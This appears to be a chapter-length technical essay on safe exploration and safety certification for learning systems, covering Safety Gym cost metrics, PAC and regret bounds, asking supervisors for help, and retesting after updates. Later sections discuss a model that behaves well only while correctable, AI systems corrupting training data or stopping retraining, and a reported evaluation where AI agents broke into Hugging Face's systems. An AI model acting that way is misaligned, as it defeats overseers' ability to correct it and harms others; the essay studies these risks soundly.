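The falls here have a different cause from the errors in the bandit theorem. Once Q-learning has found the edge route, further falls give it no useful information. It keeps falling because it estimates the value of each move as if it would make no random moves afterwards, although it still makes them.

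Sutton and Barto note that both algorithms end up on the shortest route if exploration gradually falls to zero. Suppose Q-learning has learned the edge route by journey 100 and makes a random move with probability 1/k on journey k. It would then fall about 6 times between journeys 100 and 1,000, compared with about 290 times if it kept exploring 10% of the time. Sarsa benefits only if the reduction is gradual. If an operator switches exploration off suddenly, Sarsa stays on its detour because it never learns that the edge has become safe.

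A system that is meant to keep learning in use can't stop exploring, or it would never detect that a once inferior option had improved. Q-learning never falls when tested without exploration, but it falls on one attempt in four with the exploration it does in use. The tester should therefore switch off learning, so that the snapshot stays fixed, but leave on whatever exploration the system will do in use.

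### Safety Gym and the cost rate

In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for studying errors made during learning. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued that simulators cannot reproduce everything that matters, such as how people respond to a machine, so developers would increasingly have to train systems in the real world, where errors during training would do real damage.

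In Safety Gym, a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding dangerous areas and fragile objects. Rewards measure how well it does the task, and a separate cost measures unsafe behavior. By default, each step with an unsafe interaction adds 1 to the cost. The baseline experiments set the limit at an average cost of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps.

Ray and colleagues recommended measuring the final policy's average reward, its average safety cost per episode, and the cost rate during training. They argued that a measure of safety during learning should cover everything the agent did, not only its behaviour in separate tests. In earlier studies, researchers had often compared learning curves by eye and preferred those with fewer or smaller spikes.

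They called the choice of cost rate "potentially controversial" and gave several reasons for it. A lower rate means fewer unsafe events per step. Unlike a total, the rate allows comparisons between runs of somewhat different lengths. It also counts all costs, not just those above the limit, on the grounds that equal sums of costs usually mean equal risk. But they admitted that a much longer run can "average away" a bad start, and that a run with wild swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one.

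A run that stays exactly at the limit has a cost rate of 0.025. Over the 10 million steps used to train the simpler robots, that would mean 250,000 unsafe steps. These harm nobody in a simulator, but even a tiny fraction of them would probably be unacceptable for a physical robot near people.

The baseline results compare five algorithms on 18 environments, with three runs in each. PPO and TRPO ignore safety costs. The two Lagrangian versions add a penalty for costs, raising it when costs are above the limit and lowering it when they are below. CPO tries to keep the policy within the limit at each update. In the table, PPO's result is 1 on every measure.

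| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

Algorithms with a low cost rate during training also came closest to meeting the limit at the end. Safety clearly traded off against task reward, since the Lagrangian methods earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's reward. TRPO-Lagrangian had a slightly higher cost rate than PPO-Lagrangian and a slightly better final policy on both measures, but these differences are too small to mean much with three runs per environment and hand-tuned settings.

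The last two columns are not directly comparable, because final cost counts only the excess over the limit, while the cost rate counts all cost. A policy that was always exactly at the limit would have a final cost of 0 but a cost rate well above 0. The columns therefore don't show that the Lagrangian methods were ten times less safe in training than at the end.

A system can also score well on safety without learning its task. In the four-legged robot environments, PPO-Lagrangian learned to avoid danger, with very little excess cost, but its normalized reward was 0.0.

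Safety Gym ranks an agent that exceeds the limit in the final test below every agent that meets it, however safe its training was. The cost rate matters only among agents that pass. This makes sense for choosing a policy to deploy after training in simulation. For agents that train among people, the same rule would rank a system that caused many injuries and then became safe above one that caused few and ended slightly over the limit.

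Ray and colleagues also wrote that ordinary model-free algorithms "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". These algorithms have no model of their environment to predict danger with, and those without a store of past experience soon lose what they learned earlier. This limitation is specific to particular algorithms, and a learner with a memory or a model might need fewer errors to reach the same policy.

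### Passing at the end after failing on the way

More recent experiments are much larger. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) used simulations on graphics processors to compare seven safe-learning methods and ordinary PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each method trained for 500 million steps, with ten runs per task. The cost limit was again 25 per episode.

Tomilin and colleagues found that increasing the number of runs from three to five narrowed the 95% confidence interval on a final score from about 40% of the mean on either side to 22%. Many differences between methods in older studies with three runs could therefore be due to chance.

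Tomilin and colleagues also measured violations during training for four of the methods at the easiest level. They averaged the amount by which the mean cost per episode exceeded the limit over training, then divided it by the limit. With a limit of 25, a method with a mean cost of 50 per episode throughout training scores 1. A method with a mean cost of 75 in the first half of training and 25 in the second also scores 1, although only this second method passes the final test.

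On the Humanoid Velocity task, a simulated human figure has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. All four methods met the cost limit at the end of training. Three had exceeded it earlier in training, and one of those, P3O, overshot it by an average of more than the limit itself. The fourth, FOCOPS, never exceeded the limit but barely learned the task. A table of final costs would not show these differences.

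P3O's results give some support to the idea that errors speed up learning. It learned faster than the two Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, and had the most violations on all but one of the tasks where any method broke the limit. Across all three levels, it also had the highest reward among the safe methods more often than any other. But its final policies met the limit in only 71% of cases, compared with 96% for a standard Lagrangian method, so its extra violations accompanied higher rewards but not safer final systems.

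Some violations also appear to be avoidable with little loss of learning efficiency. A Lagrangian method called PPOPID adjusts its penalty faster when unsafe behavior starts to increase. It had fewer violations than the standard version on every task where either method had any, and its average efficiency score was 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.51 for the standard version.

The order of training can matter more than the number of errors. In another experiment, Tomilin and colleagues first trained an agent with no safety constraint, then used what it had learned as the starting point for a safe-learning method. This early period of unrestricted errors helped on one of the four difficult tasks they tried. On another, where a robot arm reaches for a target, most methods ended above the safety limit. Starting with easier versions of the task worked better, improving most results on three of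 the four.

In two tasks, pushing a block and moving in a circle, every method had noticeable violations. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to the agent having to discover what is unsafe before it can avoid it. In two other tasks, none of the methods ever broke the limit, but even PPO, which ignores costs, ended up within it on those tasks. How many errors an agent makes while learning evidently depends on the task as well as the method.

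The CRAX measure counts only the cost of policies in evaluation episodes, although Ray and colleagues had argued for counting everything the agent did in training. It also ignores all costs below the limit, so an agent with a cost of 24 per episode scores 0 throughout training, just like an agent that never does anything unsafe.

### Long runs of unsafe steps

Both the cost rate and the CRAX measure are averages, so they don't show how errors are distributed over time. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) objected in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that ten brief touches of a forbidden zone count the same as one stay of ten steps, even though the long stay may be more dangerous. Brief touches can also be more informative, because they show the learner where the boundary is.

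Eckel and colleagues propose an alternative, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). An evaluator divides the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length, takes the highest value in each batch of episodes, and averages these values over batches. Eckel and colleagues calculate EMCC separately for each third of training and focus on the worst batches.

They tested it in a simple environment where an agent has to get as close as possible to the centre of a forbidden circle. In the hardest version, CPO and another method, WCSAC, had the same cost rate of 0.11. But in the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. Episodes lasted up to 50 steps, so in a full-length episode these values correspond to unsafe runs of 10 and 25 steps. The calculation even puts CPO at a disadvantage, because it takes the highest value from ten episodes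 at a time for CPO and from single episodes for WCSAC.

The order reversed in the final test, where CPO's average cost was 8.28, above the limit of 5, and WCSAC's was 0.01. The two methods are therefore equal on cost rate, but CPO is better on EMCC and WCSAC is better on the final test. WCSAC reached its safe policy after longer unsafe runs, as the trade-off would predict. However, that policy was very cautious and stayed away from the best allowed position. These results are also averages over three runs.

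EMCC can also be misleading. TRPO-Lagrangian learned to take the shortest path through the forbidden zone. Because this took about 9 unsafe steps, it had the lowest EMCC in the later parts of training in three of the four versions, even though its policy still broke the limit every time. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with average cost. Whether one long run of unsafe steps is worse than many short ones also depends on how much harm a single error can do.

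Average cost per episode is also a weak measure if episodes can end early. In a hopping robot task where a fall ends the episode, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode early in training than a competing method, partly because its episodes were shorter. Its EMCC, which adjusts for length, was higher. When cost per episode drops, an evaluator should check that the system isn't just failing sooner.

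### Learning with a safe fallback

All these methods learn about danger at least partly by experiencing it. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, point out that this may be unacceptable where safety is critical. An alternative is a safety filter, which checks each action before the system takes it and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones.

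A filter can prevent errors, but it also removes information. If it replaces several dangerous actions with the same substitute, the learner gets the same result for each and can't learn which was worst. It may then keep proposing dangerous actions and depend on the filter to stop them. A final test with the filter in place would not reveal this. The certificate would have to cover the learner and the filter together, and would lapse if anyone removed the filter.

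Cao and colleagues propose a more gradual intervention, called AutoSafe. At each step it combines the learner's action with a known safe action:

executed action = (1 − λ) × learner's action + λ × safe action.

The weight λ is close to 0 when there is little danger and rises towards 1 as the risk increases. Whenever λ is below 1, the learner's action still affects the result, so the learner keeps getting information about how to improve. The mixture also reduces exploration near danger. If λ is 0.8, random variation in the learner's action has a fifth of its usual effect. Cao and colleagues report that AutoSafe was about as safe as standard filters in simulation and performed at least as well as other safe-learning methods. They also trained it on a physical cart that balances a pole.

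The method needs a safe action for every situation and a reliable measure of risk before learning begins. For a cart and pole, engineers can work these out from the physics. For a new drug or a general-purpose assistant, we may not know in advance which actions are safe. The weight λ is meant to keep the chance of an unsafe action at each step below a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 and no further check, a million steps could include 1,000 unsafe actions.

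## When is a small total of errors not safe?

A thousand unsafe actions in a million steps is a rate of 0.1%. That may be acceptable for a cart that drops its pole, but not for a system that prescribes drugs, where one unsafe action can kill someone. A bound on the total doesn't limit how bad a single error is or determine when it will happen.

If no single error does much harm and operators can correct the system afterwards, a small total is good evidence of safety. Otherwise a certificate needs more evidence than a small total. Learning theorists have devised guarantees that count severe errors separately, but most of these still assume that the learner can recover from every error. A learner that can't recover has to ask for help before it acts, and it may have to ask very often.

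### Severe errors that never stop

Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) objected in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that a regret bound does not distinguish a few severe errors from many slight ones. Their example was a system that chooses drug treatments. If the best treatment has a loss of 0 and the worst a loss of 1, a total regret of 1,000 over a million patients could mean that 1,000 people got the worst treatment, or that everyone had a side effect with a loss of 0.001.

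They also proved that severe errors can continue forever even when a learner has a good regret bound. In a simple case of their construction, the learner gives the worst treatment to patients 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the best treatment to everyone else. It makes 100 severe errors in the first 10,000 patients and 1,000 in the first million, so its average regret falls from 1% to 0.1% and keeps falling towards zero. Its total regret grows as √T, where T is the number of patients. For most problems of this kind, that is the best rate any algorithm can guarantee in the worst case.

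A final test will usually miss these errors. After a million patients, the next snapshot gives the best treatment in every test case, and the next bad snapshot is 2,001 patients away. A snapshot picked at random from the first million has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad. Adding test cases doesn't help, because every case is run on the same snapshot. The full record of decisions shows the errors, but at this point a window of the last 1,000 patients would miss them about half the time.

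Common algorithms behave similarly to this learner. The UCB algorithm from the previous section eventually returns to every option, however badly that option did before, because the bonus grows with time. Dann and colleagues point out that well-known reinforcement learning algorithms with good regret bounds also try every action infinitely often, for the same reason. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) therefore treats regret as an average-case measure, suitable when occasional mistakes are tolerable and the system will run for a long time.

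### Counting errors by severity

An alternative is to choose a severity ε and count only the errors above it. Let N_ε be the number of rounds, over the learner's whole life, in which its policy is worse than the best one by more than ε. The learner is (ε, δ)-PAC, short for "probably approximately correct", if

P(N_ε > F) ≤ δ,

where the limit F may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, 1/ε and ln(1/δ). For example, with ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and F = 2,000, there is a 99% chance that no more than 2,000 patients will ever get a treatment that is more than 5 percentage points worse than the best.

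PAC also has another meaning. In Steier's survey, an algorithm is PAC if, with probability 1 − δ, it outputs a policy within ε of the best after a stated number of episodes. This guarantees the quality of the final policy but doesn't limit the errors made before it. The rest of this section uses the counting definition, as Dann and colleagues do.

A PAC bound does not count errors smaller than ε. In the example, every patient after the first 2,000 could get a treatment with a cure rate 4 percentage points below the best, or about 40,000 fewer cures per million patients. This happens in practice because many PAC algorithms stop learning once they find a policy within ε of the best.

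Dann and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee both that severe errors eventually stop and that the average loss goes to zero. Specifically, no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound for small ε and expected regret that grows more slowly than T, even when there are only two options with results of 0 or 1.

Suppose drug A cures 55% of patients, and drug B cures either 50% or 60%. If B is the worse drug, a PAC bound with ε below 0.05 limits how many patients can get it, say to at most 20 with a probability of 95%. Twenty results aren't enough to rule out that B is better, because each result is at least 0.8 times as likely if B cures 60% as it is if B cures 50%. So if B is the better drug, the learner still abandons it after at most 20 patients with a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.8²⁰, or about 1.1%. Everyone afterwards gets A, which cures 5 fewer people in every 100. On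 average, this comes to about 550 lost cures over a million patients, and the number grows in proportion to the number of patients, T. To avoid this loss, the learner has to keep returning to B forever, which breaks the PAC bound if B is the worse drug.

Dann and colleagues instead propose Uniform-PAC, which guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, N_ε stays within its limit for every severity ε at once. If the limit is 100/ε², at most 400 patients will ever lose more than 0.5, and at most 10,000 more than 0.1. The learner that errs on perfect squares breaks the limit of 400 with its 401st error, at patient 160,801.

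Such a guarantee also limits regret. Total regret is the area under the curve of N_ε plotted against ε, and after T patients N_ε can't exceed T. In the example,

regret ≤ ∫₀¹ min(T, 100/ε²) dε < 20√T,

which is 20,000 for a million patients. An ordinary PAC bound gives a much weaker result, because it limits errors at only one severity. Even if the designer picks the best ε for the number of patients, the regret it guarantees grows as T^(2/3).

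Uniform-PAC limits regret only with probability 1 − δ, not on average over all runs, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem. In the remaining runs, the learner may settle permanently on a bad option. A certificate based on Uniform-PAC therefore needs a smaller δ when those runs would do more harm.

Dann and colleagues also gave an algorithm, UBEV, that achieves the guarantee. Its bonus for an action depends on how often the learner has tried that action, not on elapsed time, so a bad action doesn't become attractive again just because the system has been running longer. The proof covers problems with a limited number of situations and actions, where the learner keeps separate statistics for each combination. Dann and colleagues call extending it to function approximation, which would include neural networks, a major open challenge.

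Even a Uniform-PAC guarantee doesn't limit when errors occur. One of the 400 severe errors could come at patient ten million. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that regret, PAC and Uniform-PAC all allow an arbitrarily bad policy at any given time. They propose limiting the policy's shortfall in every round, with a limit that tightens over time. This guarantee comes closest to what a certificate for the current snapshot needs, but it is hard to achieve. They prove that algorithms that favour options because they might be good, such as UCB and UBEV, cannot have a near-optimal guarantee of this kind.

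### Averages over situations

An average over situations can hide errors just as an average over time can. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, simulated an AI agent that had to choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. The 144 situations differed in the value of the task and the importance of the rule. In 60 of them, people never rewarded the agent for finishing the task, so finishing it was a violation.

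Brennan and colleagues compared two policies. One gave the task and the rule fixed weights, chosen to fit people's rewards as closely as possible. The other learned by counting how often people rewarded each choice in each situation. Both were scored on growth regret, which measures how much more slowly copies of a policy multiply than copies of the ideal policy would, averaged over situations. After 20,000 rounds, the learned policy scored 0.005 and the fixed one 0.074. But in 20 of the 60 situations where the task was forbidden, the learned policy broke the rule more often than the fixed one. In one of them, where the task had little value and the rule was very important, it broke the rule 0.69% of the time, compared with 0.02% for the fixed policy.

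These figures come from a single simulated run, but the way the two policies behave explains them. After J encounters with a forbidden task, the learned policy still does it with probability 1/(J + 2), however important the rule is. The fixed policy almost never does a forbidden task that has little value, but does it more often as its value rises. The policy with the lower average regret is therefore not necessarily safer, because safety depends on which situations can cause severe harm.

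The learned policy's violation rate in each situation falls to zero, but so slowly that the total number of violations grows without limit. Each situation comes up 139 times on average, and over that many encounters the policy can be expected to break the rule 4.5 times. The chance that it never breaks the rule is 1 in 140. The falling rate is reassuring if people can repair each violation, but if the first violation is fatal, the agent will almost certainly fail.

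### The argument for low stakes

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, argue that the total can be relied on when the stakes are low, even if future cases don't resemble the test cases. When the cases change, the system may do badly for a while, but its operators collect new data and retrain it. The losses in the meantime stay small because the stakes are low.

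The system is compared with an aligned model, which is about as capable and does what people intend. In the comparison, the aligned model takes over at some point and makes every later decision. The harm from a single decision is how much worse things turn out if the takeover happens just after it instead of just before. In the sum of these harms over all T decisions, the outcomes of the intermediate takeovers cancel out, leaving the difference in outcome between the system making every decision and the aligned model doing so.

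Let ρ be the largest possible loss from one decision, and k the number of decisions the system makes before its operators can train it on the results of the first. If the losses are convex and the feedback is correct on average, online gradient descent keeps the total loss over T decisions within order ρk√T. Dividing by T gives a bound per decision of order ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows. The table uses 1 for the unknown constant and 100 million for T.

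| Most one decision can cost (ρ) | Decisions before retraining (k) | Bound on average cost per decision |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1,000 | $1 |
| $10 | 10 | 1 cent |
| $1 billion | 10 | $1 million |

In the first two rows, retraining a hundred times sooner makes the bound a hundred times smaller. In the last row, the bound is useless because one decision could cause a billion-dollar error, even if none has. To bring the bound back down to $1, the system would have to make 10²⁰ decisions.

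### Testing the premises

The losses of neural networks are not convex in their weights, so the proof doesn't apply to them. Defenders of the argument accept this but reply that if gradient descent can't find the best network, this will hold back aligned and misaligned models alike, and that a fair comparison is with the best model training can find. This seems plausible, but if that model does more harm than the doctors it replaces, a system that matches it may still be unsafe. Critics therefore prefer to compare the system with whatever people would use without it.

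The training method also matters. Brennan and colleagues trained small networks to predict which choice people would reward. One network trained only on the newest case, and its growth regret stayed around 0.13 as it gained experience, so its total would grow in proportion to T. Another network also trained on its whole history, and its growth regret reached 0.0011. Continual retraining therefore doesn't ensure that a network's average loss falls.

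*Feedback that measures the true harm.* The argument needs an unbiased estimate of the harm each decision causes, and some harms take years to appear. Suppose a drug's side effects take five years to appear, and the system makes 1,000 decisions a day. Then k is about 1.8 million. No decision can cause more harm than ρ, so with a constant of 1 the bound adds no information once k exceeds √T, which is 10,000 in the table.

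Wrong feedback can also make the system worse. Brennan and colleagues studied a model in which an agent learns a rule from 100 cases and then moves to training that rewards only finishing the task. The agent is more likely than not to break the rule within the next 12 cases. After 100 such cases, it breaks the rule half the time. Learning the rule from 1,000 cases instead of 100 only raises the 12 cases to 37.

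People may also fail to recognise harm when they see it. A system could make thousands of small changes to a company's accounts, each of which looks harmless to the person checking it. Every decision is low-stakes, but together they could bankrupt the company. The bound would not rule this out, because it covers only the harm that the feedback measures.

The harm from a decision includes its effect on everything that follows. If the system can corrupt its training data, stop the retraining or take control of resources that people need to correct it, ρ is very large. Operators then have to prevent these actions before they can use the bound.

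Copies of the same system can also do a lot of harm before anyone retrains it. Brennan and colleagues recount that during an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents took part in breaking into the production systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Retraining might make a repeat less likely, but it can't undo the intrusion.

### Traps

In regret theory, a trap is a state from which the learner cannot recover. Suppose a plant has two valves, one that starts production, worth 1 per hour, and one that destroys the plant. The learner doesn't know which is which. If it opens neither valve for T hours, it loses T in production. If it opens one, it may destroy the plant. Whatever its strategy, its expected regret is T/2 or more for at least one of the two possible layouts. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because the learner can't get the information it needs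 without risking the plant.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that, because of traps, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T in every environment, even when there are only finitely many possible environments. Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that traps don't exist or by dividing learning into episodes, with a fresh start after each failure. Most theoretical guarantees for reinforcement learning therefore apply only if no mistake is fatal, or if many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) raises the same objection to online learning, where the standard model assumes that the learner's actions have no permanent effect on the environment.

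Both papers propose letting the learner ask a supervisor for help. In the plant, a single question to an engineer removes all the regret. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* derives a regret bound for learners that can ask for help, assuming finitely many possible environments, each with finitely many states. The cost of running such a system depends largely on how often it has to ask.

### What it costs to ask

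The simplest rule is to act only when certain. In the KWIK ("knows what it knows") framework, the learner must either give an answer accurate to within ε or say "I don't know" and receive the correct answer. With high probability, all the answers it gives must be accurate, and the number of times it says "I don't know" must stay below a limit.

The fraud filter from section 2, which has to learn a score threshold, shows the downside this can have. A KWIK learner keeps a list of all thresholds consistent with the labels so far, answers when they all agree, and otherwise asks an analyst. If the true threshold is on the list and the analyst is always right, the learner never makes an error, but how often it asks depends on the payments.

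| Payments | Possible thresholds | Most requests in 10,000 payments |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Unlimited | About 20, on average |
| Chosen by an adversary | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| Chosen by an adversary | Unlimited | 10,000 |

With random payments, the learner asks only when a payment is the lowest-scoring fraud or the highest-scoring legitimate payment so far, which soon becomes rare. With 1,024 possible thresholds, an adversary can choose payments so that each answer rules out only one threshold. The learner then needs up to 1,023 requests to avoid the errors that the halving algorithm in section 2 would make, of which there are at most 10. If the threshold can be any number, the adversary can keep choosing scores that the learner is unsure about, so the learner has to ask every time.

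At five minutes per request, an analyst would need less than two hours to answer 20 requests, but 833 hours to answer 10,000. With 10,000 requests, the learner would still be safe but would save nobody any work. A system that makes decisions faster than people can answer would have to wait or act without an answer.

Dann and colleagues note that KWIK, like PAC, allows a learner to make errors slightly smaller than ε forever, because its answers only have to be accurate to within ε. The learner's certainty is also justified only if the correct rule is on its list of possible rules. If fraudsters change their methods and no threshold separates fraud from legitimate payments any more, the learner may be certain of a wrong answer.

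A system that can't list every possible rule can still limit itself to what its supervisor might do. Suppose it has several models that predict which drug a supervising doctor would prescribe. It gives each drug with the lowest probability that any model assigns to it, and asks the doctor the rest of the time. If the doctor always prescribes either drug A or drug B, and three models put the chance of A at 70%, 60% and 50%, the system gives A 50% of the time, gives B 30% of the time and asks in the remaining 20% of cases. If a fourth model puts the chance of B at zero, the system no longer gives B on its own and asks in 50% of cases.

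As long as one of the models is right, the system never gives a drug without asking more often than the doctor would have given it. Including more models makes it more likely that one is right, but it also makes the system ask the doctor more questions. The doctor's answers gradually bring the models into agreement, so the system asks less over time. But the system is only as safe as the doctor, and it can't use a treatment that the doctor wouldn't.

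*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that is meant to do at least as well as its mentor. The agent acts as if the worst explanation of the world that it finds plausible were true. Designers can make it pessimistic enough that the probability of it never causing an unprecedented event of a given class is as close to 1 as they want. They do not have to define bad events mathematically. The agent also avoids unprecedented events that would be good, which can be a serious loss in medicine. The design is mainly of theoretical interest so far, since the paper offers no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind.

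Designers who know which action would be fatal can forbid it, or they can start the system with a strong presumption against it and let the system learn from there. Brennan and colleagues calculated the effect of a presumption worth 10,000 observations. A single agent then takes the action only 0.014 times on average in 139 encounters. But if 100 copies run at once and one copy taking the action shuts them all down, their chance of lasting through the 139 encounters is only 25%. A strict ban removes this risk, but experience can't correct the ban. In the same model, copies survive only if they make the choice that people reward, so if people want the forbidden action 5% of the time, an agent with the ban is eliminated after 20 encounters on average.

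### A model that waits

The low-stakes argument assumes that errors show up while operators can still correct them. Alignment researchers disagree about whether continued training would restrain a model that behaves well only while people can correct it. Such a model's record would contain no errors, so retraining would have nothing to correct.

A regret bound doesn't rule out a run of errors after a good record, because a learner that has made few errors can make many more and still meet the bound. Learner C from section 1 makes about 10 errors in its first 9,900 decisions. A bound of √T allows 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, so C can be wrong in 90 of the last 100 and still meet it. Defenders of such bounds answer that they want good average performance on tasks that the system repeats very often. If the bound allows 1,000 more errors, 1,001 repetitions must include at least one correct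 answer. That is a good reply when a wrong answer only wastes computing time, but not when it does permanent damage.

Those who expect continued training to help argue that it acts as a deterrent, because an update can change a model's goals faster than people could notice a problem and shut the model down. This gives the model less opportunity to act on goals of its own. They also doubt that anyone will prove a large model safe in every possible case, so they think it is worth reducing the probability of a disaster.

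Sceptics accept that continued training might make it harder for such a model to turn against its operators, but not that it makes the model less likely to have bad goals to begin with. They also question whether delay is an advantage, because a model that misbehaves early, when people can still repair the damage, gives them a warning they may not get from one that waits. A model that expects an update to change its goals might also act sooner, even with a poor chance of success.

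The disagreement depends partly on whether the model can detect when correction is no longer possible. If it can't, some of its errors will occur while people can still see and correct them. If it can, the dangerous cases are those where nobody can retrain it. Operators could try to imitate those cases in training, but the model might detect the imitation. Defenders of worst-case guarantees hope to find the problem by examining the model's internals instead, which wouldn't require waiting for an error.

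## Does a passed test still hold after the system updates?

A passed test usually doesn't hold after an update, because it is evidence about one snapshot of the system and the update produces a different one. The old result applies to the new snapshot only if there is some further reason to think the update did no harm. Developers can retest after every update, but the more updates they test, the more likely a harmful one is to pass by luck, so each test has to be stricter than the last. Even without any statistical mistakes, a series of approvals can leave the system much worse than it was at the start.

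### The rule of three

The best result a safety test can give is no failures. If a snapshot fails each case independently with probability p, it passes all n cases with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). This bound equals 0.05 when p = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n, so a snapshot with a higher failure rate has less than a 5% chance of passing every case. A tester who sees no failures in n cases can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

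To show that a system fails at most once in 10,000 cases, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total. A hospital that sees 100 suitable patients a day would take 300 days to collect 30,000 cases, and the system would have to stay unchanged during that time.

The test rejects at least 95% of snapshots that are over the limit, but that doesn't mean a snapshot that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. If a developer submits only snapshots that are over the limit, up to 5% of them pass, and every one that passes is unsafe.

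The cases also have to be independent. If a tester runs 3,000 cases ten times each on a system that always gives the same answer to the same case, the 30,000 clean results are worth only 3,000, and the limit is 1 in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor of nuclear reactor protection software who isn't sure that the tests are independent. If the assessor thinks the software may have no faults at all, more clean tests never reduce confidence, but confidence can't rise above

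θ / (θ + (1 − b)φ),

where θ is the initial probability that the software is faultless, b is the limit on its failure rate, and φ expresses the doubt about independence. With θ = 50%, φ = 5% and a limit of 1 in 10,000, the ceiling is about 91%, however long the test. Faulty software whose tests all turn out the same way would also produce a long clean record, and more tests of the same kind can't rule that out.

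### Carrying evidence across an update

The rule of three assumes the same failure probability p in every trial. If the system updates during the test, a result with no failures bounds only the average risk of the snapshots tested, much like the online-to-batch theorem in section 2. The result therefore applies to the deployed snapshot only if that snapshot is the one tested, or if an extra premise connects the two.

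One such premise is that the update changes few decisions. If the old and new snapshots differ on at most a fraction q of cases, the new risk is at most the old risk plus q. Another is that the update did not increase the risk. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 95% chance that the old snapshot is within the limit, and a 95% chance that the new one is no riskier. The chance that the new snapshot is within the limit is then at least 90%. After ten such updates, this lower bound falls to 45%.

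Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini studied how much a record of safe operation can support confidence in future safety, using autonomous vehicles as their example. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes their method, "confidence bootstrapping", which links each stage of deployment to a cautious lower limit on the chance of operating without failure over a stated future period. Operators can start with little exposure and expand it as the safe record grows. The limits come from conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states a few beliefs and calculates the worst case consistent with them.

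Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a vehicle's software has no dangerous fault. If the software does have one, its failure rate could be anything. After n kilometres without a failure, the chance of no failure in the next n kilometres is at least 97.4%. For the next n/10 kilometres, it is at least 99.6%. Neither figure depends on n, because the worst possible failure rate is always one that would probably have caused no failures for about n kilometres. Much of the confidence comes from the initial 90%, which the driving record didn't provide.

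This calculation assumes that the software stays the same, but later work has extended conservative Bayesian methods to vehicles that change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use safe operation before a change to argue for safety after it, assuming that the change was an improvement. Another method combines the earlier record with prior confidence that the software is faultless, which helps when there is little data from after the change. These methods make good use of old evidence, but they need a separate reason to believe that the update was an improvement, such as an analysis of what it changed, which is difficult to provide for a large neural network.

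### An error budget for many updates

The alternative is to test each new snapshot from scratch. If 20 harmful updates each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

If the developer knows in advance that there will be 20 tests, each can have an error allowance of 5%/20, or 0.25%. The chance that any harmful update passes is then at most 5%, and each test needs about 60,000 failure-free trials. A system that keeps learning has no planned last update, so its allowances have to shrink in a way that keeps their infinite sum within the budget. The numbers 1/k² add up to π²/6, so a developer with a total budget of δ can allow

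δ_k = 6δ / (π²k²)

for test k. With δ = 5% and a limit of one failure in 10,000, the number of failure-free trials is 10,000 × ln(1/δ_k).

| Test | Error allowance | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 35,000 |
| 10th | 0.030% | 81,000 |
| 100th | 0.00030% | 127,000 |

The number of trials needed per test grows slowly, but the first ten tests together need about 650,000, compared with 300,000 if each used the ordinary 5% level. Rejected updates also count against the error budget, because otherwise a developer could keep submitting harmful updates until one passed.

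*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this schedule in a system that modifies itself. In Jürgen Schmidhuber's original design, a Gödel machine rewrites its own code only when it has a formal proof that the change is useful. Such proofs are rarely possible for machine learning, so Wu and colleagues instead require the new snapshot to beat the current one in a statistical test on fresh cases.

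One of their tests works like a series of bets. The tester starts with 1 unit and repeatedly bets part of it that the new snapshot will score higher on the next case. If the new snapshot isn't better on average, the chance that the tester's money ever reaches 1/δ_k is at most δ_k. The tester can therefore check after every case and accept the update as soon as the money reaches 1/δ_k. With an ordinary test, stopping at the first good result would raise the error rate.

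Wu and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting an update that isn't an improvement is at most δ. The theorem holds even if the system uses all earlier results to choose its next update. It requires the developer to freeze the update before drawing the test cases and to set the error allowance before seeing any results. The system must also be unable to alter the tests, the test data or the record of the budget. If the data or the scoring rule changes, the guarantee needs a new argument.

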